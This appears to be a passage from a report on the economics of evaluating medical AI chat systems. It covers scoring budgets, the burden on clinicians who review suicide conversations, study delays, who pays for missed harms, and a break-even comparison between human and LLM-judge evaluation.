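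Teams can also combine more than two kinds of score. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for dividing a budget among several measurements that differ in price and accuracy. The method had lower error than existing ones in three tests of language model evaluation. An evaluation of medical chats might use a cheap model on every conversation, an expensive model on some and specialists on a few.

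### Costs that budgets leave out

Some evaluations distress the people who carry them out. At 15 minutes a conversation, each clinician who validated VERA-MH spent about 11 hours reading, mostly about suicide. They did this as part of their ordinary jobs, so the study's costs may not include their time or the mental health support available to them. Playing a suicidal patient all day may distress an actor even more. One hour of paid rest or support for every ten hours of work would raise the labor cost by 10 percent, which is small enough to include from the start.

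Delay can make an expensive study obsolete. Tu and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that Google had built on PaLM 2, a model from 2023, but the journal article appeared in April 2025. Peer review accounts for some of that time. Scoring need not take long, since 239 hours divided among 33 specialists is about seven hours each. Recruiting and training the specialists and matching their schedules can take much longer. Even Transluce's automated evaluation came too late to test the older models in their consumer apps.

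A wrong verdict can cost far more than the test. Before Step 2 Clinical Skills began, the National Board of Medical Examiners argued that removing a bad doctor from practice costs far more than keeping one out. Tsichlis and colleagues asked why students should pay the whole cost of an examination if it saves other people money. In AI evaluation, by contrast, a developer pays to test its own system, but patients bear much of the harm if a test misses something, so the developer has less reason to pay for a better test.

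In an AMIE-sized study, using actors and specialists costs about $37,000 more than running the automated version. If releasing an unsafe system would do $10 million of damage, the human study pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that release by 0.37 percentage points. A reduction of that size is plausible when the decision is whether to release a system, since VERA-MH's LLM judges missed roughly a fifth of the most harmful conduct. The human study is much less likely to be worth the extra $37,000 when a developer is choosing between two drafts of a prompt and can reverse the choice the next day.
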